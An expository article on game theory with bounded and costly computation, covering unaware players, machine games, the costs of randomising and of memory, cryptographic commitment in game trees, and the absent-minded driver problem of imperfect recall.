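# Computation as part of play in extensive-form games, and the discovery of new moves by thinking

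## Extensive-form games, costly thinking and unconsidered moves

An extensive-form game is a mathematical model of situations where people act in turn and each person's result depends on what the others do. The model is a tree in which each branching point is a moment when someone has to move, each branch is a move open to that person, and each endpoint gives a payoff for every player. Economists use these trees to study bargaining and auctions, and chess can be described the same way.

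Game theorists usually assume that players know the whole game tree and can reason about it without using time or other resources. Real players often satisfy neither condition. A chess player runs out of time long before she has followed every line of play, and an investor may never have heard of the hedging strategy that a rival is using against her. To drop both assumptions, a theorist has to treat thinking as something that players do during the game and that uses resources, and allow that it may turn up a move or a whole plan that the player did not have in mind at the start.

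### The parts of a game tree

The formal definition is built on histories, which are sequences of moves from the start of the game. A history is complete if it ends the game. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) uses the standard textbook version: a finite set of players, a finite set of histories, a rule for who moves after each incomplete history, and for each player a function that assigns a number to every complete history. "Nature", a stand-in for chance, may also move, and its moves have given probabilities. Every initial part of a history is also a history, so the histories form a tree.

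Players do not always see what has happened. A card player may have to bet without knowing which card her opponent drew, and the tree then contains several points that look the same to her. Together, these points form an information set. The same moves must be available at every point in the set, or she could tell the points apart by her options.

A strategy assigns a move, or a probability for each available move, to every information set at which the player might have to act. Maschler, Solan and Zamir, in *Game Theory*, illustrate this with a chess program, which needs an instruction for any situation that could arise. That includes situations that the player's own earlier moves would prevent. Halpern and Rêgo call such a strategy a "universal plan" and point out that it makes sense only for a player who knows the tree, and so knows in advance every situation that can come up.

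### A small example

Halpern and Rêgo use a game with two players, A and B. A moves first and plays either down, which ends the game, or across, which passes the move to B. B then plays down or across, and the game ends.

| A's move | B's move | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | none | 1 | 1 |
| across | down | 2 | 3 |
| across | across | 0 | 2 |

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts at the last decision and works towards the first. If B gets to move, he receives 3 from playing down and 2 from playing across, so he plays down. A can therefore replace B's part of the tree with the payoffs (2,3). She then gets 2 from playing across and 1 from playing down, so she plays across.

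A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. In one equilibrium, A plays across and B plays down. Switching alone would reduce A's payoff from 2 to 1, or B's from 3 to 2. In another, A plays down and B plans to play across if he gets to move. A would get 0 instead of 1 by switching to across, and B gets 1 whatever he plans because he never moves.

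Sequential equilibrium excludes that second equilibrium, which rests on a plan that B would regret carrying out. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs, where a belief gives the probability of each point in an information set once play has arrived there. Given those beliefs, each player's plan must be optimal at every one of that player's information sets, including those that play does not reach. Where play can arrive, the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. Elsewhere, they must be the limit of the beliefs that would follow if players made every unplanned move with some small probability, as those probabilities shrink to zero. B's information set contains only one point, so beliefs don't affect his choice, and he must plan to play down because it is the only optimal move there.

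Most of this theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that players remember everything they knew and did earlier in the game. In the tree, the paths to any two points in one of a player's information sets must contain the same sequence of her own earlier information sets and moves. A player who computes with little memory may not satisfy this condition, so *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014) extends a definition of sequential equilibrium for games of imperfect recall.

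Now suppose that B's down move has never occurred to A. The game she thinks she is playing, her perceived game, has only two endings: she plays down for (1,1), or she plays across and B plays across for (0,2). She compares 1 with 0 and plays down. Her reasoning is sound, but both players get less than they would have at (2,3). Halpern and Rêgo conclude that Nash equilibrium is the wrong tool for this case. A would play across if she knew that B was going to play down, but she cannot even consider that possibility.

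An observer who sees only the play could easily mistake A's oversight for the second Nash equilibrium, in which A has considered B's down move and expects him not to make it. In both cases A moves down and the payoffs are (1,1). If someone then mentions B's down move to A, she learns nothing about the tree unless she had overlooked the move, in which case she sees a new tree, notices that B prefers 3 to 2, and has a reason to switch to across.

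### Uncertainty, uncomputed consequences and unawareness

Players can fall short of full knowledge in three ways, and each calls for a different treatment.

Game theory handles ordinary uncertainty well. Suppose that chance decides before play whether B can play down, and that A does not see the result but gives probability *p* to the move being blocked. The tree now begins with a move by nature, and A has one information set with two points in it. If she plays across, she gets 0 when the move is blocked and 2 when it is not, so her average payoff is 2(1 − *p*). That beats the sure payoff of 1 when *p* is below one half. A does not know which possibility holds, but she has both in mind and can weigh them. Halpern and Rêgo get the same threshold when *p* is instead the probability that B has not thought of his own down move, so a player can be uncertain in this ordinary way about what another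 player has overlooked.

Chess shows a different shortfall, since a player knows the rules but has not worked out what follows from them. Maschler and his co-authors open their textbook with a theorem they credit to John von Neumann: either White has a winning strategy, or Black has one, or each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. They assume a limit on the number of turns, and their first proof uses backward induction, which takes a position near the end, replaces everything after it with the result of best play, and repeats the step until only the opening position is left. In principle the proof shows how to find the strategy, but nobody has been able to carry out the procedure, and nobody knows which of the three alternatives is true.

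The obstacle is the size of the game. Simon and Schaeffer (1992) write in *The game of chess* that "difficulty in chess is computational difficulty." White has 20 possible opening moves. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon estimated that, from a position in the middle of a game, eight further moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In two positions he tried, a selective search of the kind he thought chess players use cut the number to fewer than 100. Simon observed that every position is in fact won, lost or drawn, but the player can only sort positions into ones that look clearly won, clearly lost, "won or drawn" and so on.

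A cannot work out by thinking whether chance has blocked B's move, because she lacks a piece of information, whereas everything the chess player wants to know follows from rules she has already learned. A reasoner without limits would have no doubt about the chess position. Standard solution concepts describe that unlimited reasoner, so their recommendations can be odd. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) describes a game in which a single player sees a long number and may guess whether it is prime. A right guess pays $10, a wrong guess costs $10, and saying nothing pays $1. The only Nash equilibrium is to give the right answer, however long the number is. Most people facing a very long number would sensibly take the dollar, because finding the answer would take more effort than it is worth.

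Unawareness, finally, is not having a possibility in mind at all. A is unaware of B's down move if it has never occurred to her. This differs from giving the move a low or even zero probability, since a player who assigns a probability to a move has already thought of it. Techniques that go back to the game theorist John Harsanyi let a modeller turn many kinds of ignorance about a game into uncertainty over an initial move by nature, but Halpern and Rêgo note that they all assume the players are aware of every possible move. The difficulty also arises outside games. According to a project summary in the grants database Grantome, Modica and Rustichini (1994) and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) showed that the standard models of incomplete information, which list the possible states of the world, cannot represent unawareness.

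It is debatable how far unawareness differs from not having computed the consequences of a move. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that "lack of awareness" can be read as "unable to compute", and they apply the idea to chess. Their player is aware of only the part of the game tree she has explored, and she estimates the value of the positions at its edge, much as chess programs do. An argument for this reading is that both conditions leave a player with an incomplete tree that thinking can extend.

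The two still differ in what the player knows about her own situation. A chess player can list the legal moves in any position, and she knows that the game continues beyond the point where her analysis stopped. In the small example, A cannot name B's down move and does not suspect that anything is missing. This matters as soon as thinking takes effort, because the chess player has a reason to think further and A sees no reason to.

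Chess also shows that a discovery need not involve a new move. A winning combination may consist entirely of moves the player already knows, but she still has to think to find the plan that puts them together.

### Where the question comes from

Simon recognized both limits in the 1950s. The first version of his paper (Simon 1953) offered a model of rational choice for organisms with limited computational ability. One element of the model in the published version is the subset of alternatives that the organism "considers", which may be smaller than the set open to it. But Simon's main objection to the classical theory was that computing the optimal action may be too hard. The theory requires a chooser to assign definite payoffs to all outcomes and rank them completely, and he found no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in situations of any complexity.

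A research project by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, funded by the US National Science Foundation (award number 1214844), included the idea that the two limits interact during play, so that computing changes what a player is aware of. The project's description, reproduced on Grantome, starts from Simon's observation that chess players are not irrational when they fail to play optimally, because finding the best response would take too much effort. Halpern and Pass had already developed machine games, in which each player chooses a program to play for her and the program's complexity affects her payoff. But that model covered only normal-form games, where each player makes a single choice and observes nothing during play.

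In an extensive-form game, players can think between moves, and "computation becomes an explicit part of the game". As an agent computes, his understanding of the game improves and "he may become aware of more options". The earlier model had passed over the difficulty that a player comparing programs needs beliefs about how long each will run, and must compute those beliefs too.

These are statements of intent. The description calls the link between computation and awareness an intuition, and says there "should be" deep connections to explore. One paper that acknowledges the award, *Computational extensive-form games* (2016) by Halpern, Pass and Seeman, defines solution concepts for computationally bounded players of a fixed finite game. A later award to Halpern, from 2017 to 2022, was also meant to fund work on the same question. Its summary, also on Grantome, repeats that computing may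 make an agent aware of more options, and adds that it may sharpen his judgments of uncertainty and change his utility function.

To model such a player, an analyst decides what limits her computation and adds that computation to the tree as separate moves. The analyst also describes which histories each player has in mind at each point, and works out when further search is worth the effort for a player who cannot know what she will find. If she finds something, the model needs a rule for how she revises her beliefs and plans. The analyst can then solve the game and test the result against what people do.

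## Choosing how computation is limited: a price or a bound

An analyst can limit a player's computation with a price or a bound. A price lets the player think for as long as they like but reduces their payoff for doing so. A bound rules out some strategies, however much they would earn. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation*, Halpern and Pass (2008) trace bounds to work by Abraham Neyman in 1985 and prices to work by Ariel Rubinstein in 1986. Both studied players who have a very simple machine play the game for them.

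### Finite automata

A finite automaton has a fixed list of internal states. Each state comes with a move, and a rule determines the next state from the current one and the opponent's last move. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. When the game is repeated, an automaton that always defects needs one state. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

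Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, has each player choose an automaton to play an infinitely repeated game. The player wants the highest average payoff and, among the automata that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. Although size only breaks ties, two tit-for-tat automata are not an equilibrium. Neither ever defects, so a player can drop the unused defecting state by switching to an automaton that always cooperates. Her opponent then gains by always defecting. Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, analyse the equilibria of this "machine game" for players who care about their payoff and the number of states.

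Neyman, in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, limits the size of the players' automata without changing their preferences, in games with a fixed number of rounds. Counting only strategies that depend on the opponent's moves alone, a player has 128 strategies in a three-round prisoner's dilemma and 2¹⁰²³ in a ten-round one. Players with no size limit would defect in every round. With a limit, even a very large one, cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome if the game is long enough.

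Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, doubt that this explains why people cooperate. The equilibrium strategies in this line of work require players to remember a stretch of random moves, which takes a large automaton, and it is hard to believe that people do this. Halpern and Pass put a price on computation instead of a bound.

### A game in which players choose programs

In a Bayesian machine game, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. Nature then draws a type for each player, a string of 0s and 1s that holds the player's private information. The program reads the type, may toss coins, and outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a whole number to the program together with the part of the type it read and the random bits it used, so the same program can have low complexity on one input and high complexity on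 another.

Player *i*'s utility is *u*ᵢ(*t*, *a*, *c*), where *t*, *a* and *c* list all players' types, actions and complexities. The player's expected utility is the average of *u*ᵢ over the types and the coin tosses. Nash equilibrium is defined as usual, with programs in place of strategies. Because *c* includes the other players' complexities, the model also covers races, in which a player cares only that her program finishes before her rival's.

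Complexity can mean running time, memory, program length or, as in Rubinstein's model, the program's number of states. It can also mean the effort of finding a new strategy and switching to it. Game theorists often accept an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, because they assume nobody would bother to change for so little. Deducting slightly more than ε from a player's payoff for switching makes this assumption explicit and turns the approximate equilibrium into an exact one.

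An analyst who is free to choose the penalties for computation can make any computable strategy the best one by penalizing every alternative enough, and so can "explain" any behaviour. Halpern and Pass concede this, but reply that people do keep using strategies they know to be poor because changing is a nuisance. That is true, but it doesn't tell the analyst how large the penalty is, so the explanation is only as good as the independent reasons for the penalty it assumes.

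The model also treats players as experienced. They know the complexity of every program on every input, and choosing among programs doesn't count as computation. An analyst can make running times uncertain by letting the complexity function depend on a type drawn for nature, but the players still know the probabilities of those running times without having to compute them.

### The primality bet

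In Halpern's bet on whether a long number is prime, a player wins 10 for a right answer, loses 10 for a wrong one and gets 1 for not answering. If the player uses a program that tests the number at a cost of *c*, the player earns 10 − *c*, so testing is better than not answering only if *c* is below 9.

The threshold of 9 assumes that guessing doesn't help, which depends on how nature draws the number. Halpern does not specify this. Around 2¹⁰⁰, only about one whole number in 70 is prime. If nature draws uniformly from numbers of that size, a program that always answers "not prime" is right nearly 99% of the time and earns about 9.7 on average. Guessing is then better than staying silent, and testing is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.3. The threshold is 9 if nature instead tosses a fair coin to decide whether to deal a prime or a composite number, because a blind guess then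 earns 0 on average, which is worse than silence.

Halpern and Pass avoid the difficulty with different payoffs. Their player sees a random odd number and gets 2 for correctly saying whether it is prime, −1000 for a wrong answer and 1 for staying silent. About one odd number in 35 of that size is prime, so answering "not prime" without testing loses about 27 on average, and testing is better than silence only if it costs less than 1.

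The bet also shows that a program can be the best choice before play and a poor one afterwards. Suppose testing costs so much that the best program gives no answer on any number. For any particular prime, however, the best program is one that prints "prime" without computing anything. This cannot happen in a standard game, because a player whose strategy did badly for one type could correct it for that type. Here the correction itself takes computing, since the program would have to work out which numbers are prime.

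Halpern and Pass point out that the comparison on a single number assumes the player already knows whether it is prime. To model a player who has seen the number and still doesn't know, they suggest using two states of nature, one in which it is prime and one in which it is composite, with a probability for each. Only one of these states is mathematically possible, but the player can't tell which. The distinction matters more when players can reconsider in the middle of a game. *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* defines its solution concept for that setting.

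### Rock-paper-scissors when randomising costs something

In standard theory, every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each option with probability one third. Halpern and Pass show that this game has no equilibrium if randomising slightly reduces a player's payoff.

In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. A player is charged 1 for a program that always makes the same choice and 2 for one that randomises. Suppose player 1 randomises in equilibrium. Her average payoff before charges is a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors would each earn against her opponent, so at least one of the three does as well as the mixture. Always playing that option would lower her charge by 1, so randomising can't be part of an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to player 2, so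 both must make fixed choices. But if one always plays rock, the other does better with paper, and the first then does better with scissors, so no pair of programs is an equilibrium. This holds for any charges that are equal for the three fixed choices and higher for randomising.

The problem can arise without any direct charge for randomness. Suppose that the first 10,000 steps of every program are free and that there is a charge for later steps. A program can choose each move with probability 1/3 by tossing a fair coin twice, playing rock on two heads, paper on heads then tails, and scissors on tails then heads, and starting again on two tails. But it may have to start again any number of times. If it must stop after *T* tosses, it has 2ᵀ equally likely sequences to divide among three moves, and 2ᵀ isn't divisible by 3, so the probabilities can't be equal. Some fixed reply does at least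 as well as any other against the resulting mixture and is free, so the earlier argument still applies. Players can still come extremely close to an equilibrium by using this method within the free 10,000 steps and playing rock if every toss comes up tails.

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising does not reduce a player's payoff. They assume a finite set of deterministic programs and a finite set of types. A player may toss coins to pick a program, and her payoff is reduced only for the computation that program does. Choosing a program is then like choosing a move in an ordinary finite game, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in mixed strategies.

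This leaves a gap, because the equilibrium probabilities could be numbers that no program can compute. Halpern and Pass close it by noting that the equilibrium conditions are polynomial inequalities. By a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg, such inequalities have a solution in computable numbers whenever they have one in real numbers, as long as the payoffs and probabilities in the game are computable. A program can then randomise exactly by tossing a coin for binary digits until they determine which option to take. With probability 1 it stops after finitely many tosses, but no fixed number is always enough, so Halpern and Pass's theorem needs the tosses to be free.

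The assumption that randomization is free is easier to accept on an interpretation that Halpern and Pass take from the game theorist Robert Aumann. Each player uses a fixed program, so no one randomizes. The equilibrium probabilities describe what the other players believe about which program that player uses.

When using randomness does lower a player's payoff, the player may not need much of it. Halpern and Pass cite a finding by Walker and Wooders (2001) that professional tennis players vary the direction of their serve, but switch sides too often for the choices to be independent. If randomizing lowers the server's payoff and predicting lowers the receiver's, a weak imitation of randomness can be part of an equilibrium. In Halpern and Pass's simplified game, the server stretches a short random string into a long one with a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random to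 anyone with limited computing power. The receiver could guess slightly better than chance, but the effort would lower his payoff by more than the better guesses would raise it.

### Tit for tat and the cost of counting rounds

For the prisoner's dilemma, Halpern and Pass use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −5, 5 |
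| Defect | 5, −5 | −3, −3 |

If the players know they will play exactly *N* rounds, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. Neither player has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because nothing follows it, and therefore neither has a reason to cooperate in any earlier round. People in experiments often cooperate anyway, and earn more than players who follow the theory.

Suppose both players use tit for tat. The best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 5 − 3 = 2 because the opponent has no later round in which to retaliate. To do this, a program has to count rounds, which tit for tat doesn't do. In this version of the game, each program receives the opponent's previous move as an input, so tit for tat needs no memory of its own and runs on a single state.

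Suppose we subtract a charge α from the payoff of any program that uses memory, and multiply a payoff in round *m* by δᵐ, where the discount factor δ is below 1. The gain from defecting in the last round is then 2δᴺ. With δ = 0.9 and 50 rounds, this is 2 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.01, so even a small charge exceeds it. In a ten-round game the gain is about 0.70, so the charge would have to be much higher to prevent the defection.

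A player might also try to profit without using memory, by defecting earlier. If she first defects in round *k*, she gains 2δᵏ, but tit for tat defects in the next round, and she loses at least 6δᵏ⁺¹. At δ = 0.9, she loses at least 5.4 for every 2 she gains. Or she could use a program that defects at random and hope that it does so only at the end. A program without memory can't distinguish the last round from the one before it, so it is at least as likely to defect too early as to defect for the first time in the last round. Halpern and Pass show that defecting at random loses on average if δ is above one half. If δ is above one half, the game has more than two rounds, and α is at least 2δᴺ, then it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use tit for tat.

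The result holds even if only one player is penalized for using memory. The other player then cooperates until the last round and defects in that round, and the player penalized for using memory still does best with tit for tat.

The same pair of strategies is not an equilibrium in Rubinstein's model, where the game repeats forever. The results differ partly because the two models measure complexity differently. Rubinstein's automaton needs a second state to punish, and it never uses that state. Halpern and Pass give the program the opponent's last move without lowering the player's payoff, but they lower the payoff for counting. They propose testing which measure is right for people by giving players a counter that shows how many rounds remain. If players then start defecting near the end, remembering the round number was probably a real burden. Halpern and Pass mention that competitive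 swimmers already use counters to track laps.

### Bounds, and the game of the sealed envelope

The simplest bound is a fixed limit on the machine. *Will AI Trade?* (2025), for example, models algorithmic agents whose sequences of moves eventually repeat, because a machine with finite memory can produce only such sequences. An agent's "rationality level" is the length of the repeating part. In the basic model, an agent must use a pattern of exactly that length, but a later version lets a strong agent pretend to be a weak one.

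A fixed limit on computation does not guarantee a Nash equilibrium. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (2015) gives a counterexample in which every program may run for at most *T* steps. The players first play matching pennies, in which a player who doesn't randomise can be exploited. Whoever has more running time left then gets a bonus, which in effect penalises players for using steps that the limit allows. If producing a random bit takes computational effort, the game has no Nash equilibrium.

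*Computational extensive-form games*, by Halpern and colleagues, applies a bound from cryptography to game trees. In its main example, player 1 secretly chooses 0 or 1 and seals her choice in an envelope. Player 2 chooses 0 or 1, and player 1 then opens or destroys the envelope. She wins 1 from player 2 if she opens it and the choices differ, and loses 1 to him otherwise. Player 2's information set contains two histories, one for each possible content of the envelope. If both players choose 0 or 1 with equal probability and player 1 opens the envelope, each gets 0 on average, and neither can improve on that.

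Two players without an envelope can use a commitment scheme. Player 1 turns her choice and some random bits into a string and sends it to player 2. Later she can send a key that lets him check what she chose. The scheme is binding, meaning that no key can make the string open to the other choice. It is also hiding, meaning that player 2 cannot feasibly work out her choice from the string alone. Cryptographers generally assume that such schemes exist, though nobody has proved it.

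Player 2 now has complete information in the standard sense, because he sees the string and the string determines player 1's choice. With unlimited computing power, he would work out her choice, match it and win every time, so the standard analysis gives player 1 a payoff of −1 in this game and 0 in the game with the envelope. But the two games should be strategically the same for players who can't break the scheme, and Halpern and colleagues set out to define that equivalence precisely.

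#### Why the game has to grow

Cryptographers usually treat a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. This definition limits only growth, so it excludes nothing in a single finite game. For keys of any one length, there are finitely many commitment strings, so a program could contain a table listing each string with the choice it hides.

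Halpern and colleagues therefore replace the single game with a sequence *G*₁, *G*₂, and so on, in which the keys get longer. A strategy is one program that has to play every game in the sequence, and no single table covers them all.

They express "can't tell apart" in the same way. Let *X*ₙ be the random string that player 2 sees in game *n* when player 1 has committed to 0, and *Y*ₙ the string he sees when she has committed to 1. The two are computationally indistinguishable if, for every randomised polynomial-time program *D*,

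|Pr[*D*(*X*ₙ) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*Y*ₙ) = 1]| ≤ ε(*n*),

where ε is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/*n*ᶜ for every constant *c*. The function 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/*n*¹⁰ is not, although 1/*n*¹⁰ is the smaller of the two until *n* reaches 59. Player 2 may still do slightly better than guessing, but his advantage shrinks faster than any polynomial rate.

#### When the sequence represents the original game

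Halpern and colleagues then define when such a sequence represents an underlying game *G*, here the game with the envelope. Each history in *G*ₙ must correspond to a history in *G* of the same length, with the same player to move or, if the game has ended, the same payoffs. Many commitment strings can correspond to the single act of sealing a 0. Each strategy in *G* must also have a polynomial-time counterpart that produces almost exactly the same distribution of outcomes.

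The most demanding condition applies when everyone follows the counterparts of strategies in *G* except one player, who cheats by using some other polynomial-time program. The outcomes must then be computationally indistinguishable from outcomes she could have produced in *G* itself. In the envelope example, a program for player 2 that violated this condition would have to react differently to commitments to 0 and to 1, which would break the commitment scheme.

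Halpern and colleagues prove from these conditions that if two histories lie in the same information set of *G*, a bounded player can't distinguish the corresponding histories in the sequence, provided that the players use the counterpart strategies. An information set can therefore represent a fact that a player hasn't observed, or one that is contained in what she has observed but that she can't extract. The proviso is needed because if player 1 carelessly builds her commitment from a few predictable random bits, player 2 may be able to read it. The histories he can distinguish then depend on how she plays, which never happens in a standard game.

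#### Equilibrium up to a negligible gain

A polynomial-time player may have no best strategy. For any program player 2 uses to attack the commitment, there might be another polynomial-time program that runs a little longer and succeeds a little more often. Halpern and colleagues therefore call a set of programs a computational Nash equilibrium if no polynomial-time deviation gains more than a negligible amount.

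By their main theorem, if the sequence represents the simple game *G*, the counterpart of any Nash equilibrium of *G* is a computational Nash equilibrium of the sequence. Suppose instead that a player could gain a non-negligible amount by deviating. By the condition on cheating, the outcomes of this deviation would be indistinguishable from those of some strategies in *G*. But those strategies gain nothing, because the players started from an equilibrium of *G*. A program could then tell the outcomes apart by sampling from both and comparing the average payoffs, which is a contradiction. Halpern and colleagues prove a similar theorem for sequential equilibrium when *G* has perfect recall.

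The converse of the theorem fails, for example, if the payoffs change so that both players get 1 if their choices match, 0 if they don't and −1 if player 1 keeps her choice sealed. With a real envelope, the players can both choose 0, both choose 1, or both randomise and match half the time. With commitment strings, player 1 can also choose at random but use a key that player 2 knows, so that he reads her choice and matches it every time. This is an equilibrium of the sequence, but no pair of strategies with a sealed envelope can reproduce it.

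In practice, this lets a cryptographer show that a protocol represents a simple game, and a game theorist then analyse only the simple game. Halpern and colleagues use this for players who want to choose at random between several equilibria without a trusted third party. Player 1 commits to a number, player 2 announces one, and player 1 reveals hers. The sum picks an equilibrium from an agreed list, and neither player can control the choice. If player 1 refuses to reveal her number, everyone plays an equilibrium that is at least as bad for her as any other. This threat is credible because nobody gains by departing from an equilibrium. The method does not yet cover every protocol, because in some commitment schemes the same string can reveal either choice, depending on the key, so it does not correspond to a single move in the simple game.

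### What each choice can express

An analyst can express a fixed bound on the number of steps as a price by making the first *T* steps free and charging a prohibitive amount for any more, as Halpern and Pass do in a variant of the primality bet. Some models can use either form. *Modeling Precomputation In Games Played Under Computational Constraints* (Orton, 2021) studies chess players who memorise strong moves before a match. Its main model charges for each memorised position, but Orton notes that efficient algorithms also exist for a hard limit on the number of positions. He chose the charge because it gave the fastest algorithms.

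A polynomial-time bound is different because it depends on how effort grows, not on how much there is. An example from Halpern and Pass illustrates this, although they use it for another purpose. A safe contains a secret worth $1,000,000, and its combination has 40 binary digits. Someone offers to sell the first 20. The standard theory of the value of information gives these digits no value, because they carry no information about the secret itself. But they are valuable to a player who pays for computing, because they reduce the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million.

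A polynomial-time bound doesn't capture how much easier the search becomes when the player learns half the digits. With 40 digits, trying every combination takes a fixed number of steps, so the bound allows it even when no digits are known. If the combination has *n* digits and *n* grows, the search is infeasible even with half the digits known, because 2ⁿᐟ² also outgrows every polynomial.

A price also gives a player a reason to stop thinking. Halpern and Pass describe someone who has to guess a hidden bit, wins 1 if she is right and loses *c* for each noisy signal she reads. Suppose that each signal is right 70% of the time, that *c* is 0.02, and that she decides in advance how many to read and goes with the majority. Her expected payoff after these deductions is about 0.724 with three signals, 0.737 with five and 0.734 with seven. She does best to read five and ignore the rest, whereas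 a polynomial-time bound would let her read all seven without any deduction. Halpern and Pass offer this early stopping as an explanation of why people give too much weight to first impressions.

A bound is better than a price for modeling things that a player can never work out. With a price, the analyst would have to set the price of breaking a commitment scheme, and a large enough payoff would make the attempt worthwhile. With a polynomial-time bound, the scheme holds against every feasible attack once the keys are long enough, but this guarantee applies only in the limit. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* notes that an equilibrium for a sequence of games with polynomial-time players may not be an equilibrium of any single game in the sequence. An analyst studying one game with a fixed key length therefore can't conclude from the guarantee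 alone that the players have nothing to gain by deviating.

A price on computation suits a model of discovery better than a bound does, because the model needs players who can think a little, see what they have found and decide whether to go on. The Bayesian machine game doesn't yet describe such players. Halpern and Pass extend it to game trees by letting nature act as a go-between, which receives each move as a message and passes on whatever the other players may see. A program can then respond to events, but the player still chooses it once, before the game begins, and the price depends on a single number for the program's complexity. That number measures how much computing took place, but not when the player did it or what she knew at the time.

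## Writing the steps of a computation as moves in the game

Someone who starts a long calculation may stop halfway because she has already learned enough. Halpern and Pass model that decision in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (preliminary version 2013, journal version 2019). Players choose programs to play for them, as in any machine game, but each step of a program is a move in the game tree.

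### From a program's run to a game tree

The programs are Turing machines. Each machine has an input tape, a work tape and an output tape, and is in one of a fixed list of internal states. At each step it reads one symbol from the input tape and one from the work tape. For each combination of state and symbols, a table specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves along each tape and which state it enters next. The machine stops when it enters a halting state. If the machine randomises, the table instead gives probabilities, which must be ones that fair coin tosses can produce.

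At the root of the tree, each player's private information is on her input tape. The players first choose their machines simultaneously. They then continue to move simultaneously, and each move is one step of a player's machine. A machine that halts early waits for the others. When all the machines have halted, their outputs become the players' actions in the underlying game, and payoffs depend on those actions and on the complexity of the machines.

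A history in this tree records every player's machine, its current state, and what is on its tapes. A player can't act on all of that, so Halpern and Pass put two histories in the same information set if the player's machine and its state are the same in both. Each information set therefore corresponds to a pair (*M*, *q*) of a machine and its state. The state is meant to represent what the player knows at that point. One could also include the symbols the machine is about to read, but Halpern and Pass note that this would not change their results.

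In a standard game the analyst specifies the information sets, but here the player determines them by choosing a machine. If her machine enters one state after reading a 0 and another after reading a 1, she can treat the two cases differently from then on. If it enters the same state in both cases, she forgets which symbol it read, which can be rational when extra states lower her payoff.

### The dispute over forgetful players

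Game theorists disagree about what rational play means for a player who forgets and so lacks perfect recall. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) started the dispute with a few one-player problems.

In one of them, chance moves left or right with equal probability and the player sees which. She can stop or go on. If she goes on, she forgets what chance did and has to choose left or right herself. Her payoffs are:

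| Chance's move | She stops | She goes on and chooses left | She goes on and chooses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Her best plan is to stop if chance moves left, and otherwise to go on and choose right. This gives her (2 + 4)/2 = 3 on average. But once chance has moved left, the plan gives her only 2, and she could get 3 by going on and choosing left, so she wants to abandon the plan at a point she always knew she might reach.

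Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, attribute the problem to the information sets. If the player changes her plan after chance moves left, and remembers the change, she will choose left after one chance move and right after the other, although the tree marks the two cases as indistinguishable to her. The tree describes her knowledge poorly even if she keeps to the plan, because when she has to choose between left and right, she can work out that chance moved right, since otherwise she would have stopped.

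The problem that drew most of the attention is about an absent-minded driver. He is planning his drive home from a bar along a highway with two exits that look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he takes neither he ends up at a motel (worth 1). If he can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving. But once he is at an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so leaving the highway would earn him 2 on average instead of 1.

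The conflict remains even if the driver randomises. If he takes each exit with probability *p*, he earns 4*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² on average, which has a maximum of 4/3 at *p* = 1/3. With that plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so over many trips three-fifths of the exits he reaches are first exits. If he uses these proportions as his beliefs at an exit, and can choose a new probability for this exit and any later one, he will choose 2/3 instead of 1/3.

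In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry agreed that the driver reasons differently in the bar and on the road, but denied that this is a paradox. On their view, he controls only what he does at the exit he has reached. He is at the first exit with probability 3/5, where leaving gets him 0, and at the second with probability 2/5, where leaving gets him 4, so leaving averages 1.6. Driving on gets him 1 if he is at the second exit, and an average of 2 if he is at the first, because he will then take the second with probability 1/3. That also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from his plan.

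Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied to this and several other proposals. Most of them also recommend leaving with probability 1/3, but for different reasons. Gilboa, for example, treats the driver as two separate agents, neither of whom controls the other. Lipman describes a driver who assumes that he will also follow the strategy he picks now at any later exit. The only probability of leaving that such a driver would not want to revise is 5/9, although that strategy is worth only about 1.19 when evaluated at the bar.

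Piccione and Rubinstein saw no compelling reason to prefer any one of these assumptions. They asked why a driver who changes his action now should treat the change as no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They agreed with the game theorist Ken Binmore that the right approach would stay unclear until theorists had satisfactory algorithmic models of the players. They had also deliberately left out the trade-off between having more memory and the resources it requires.

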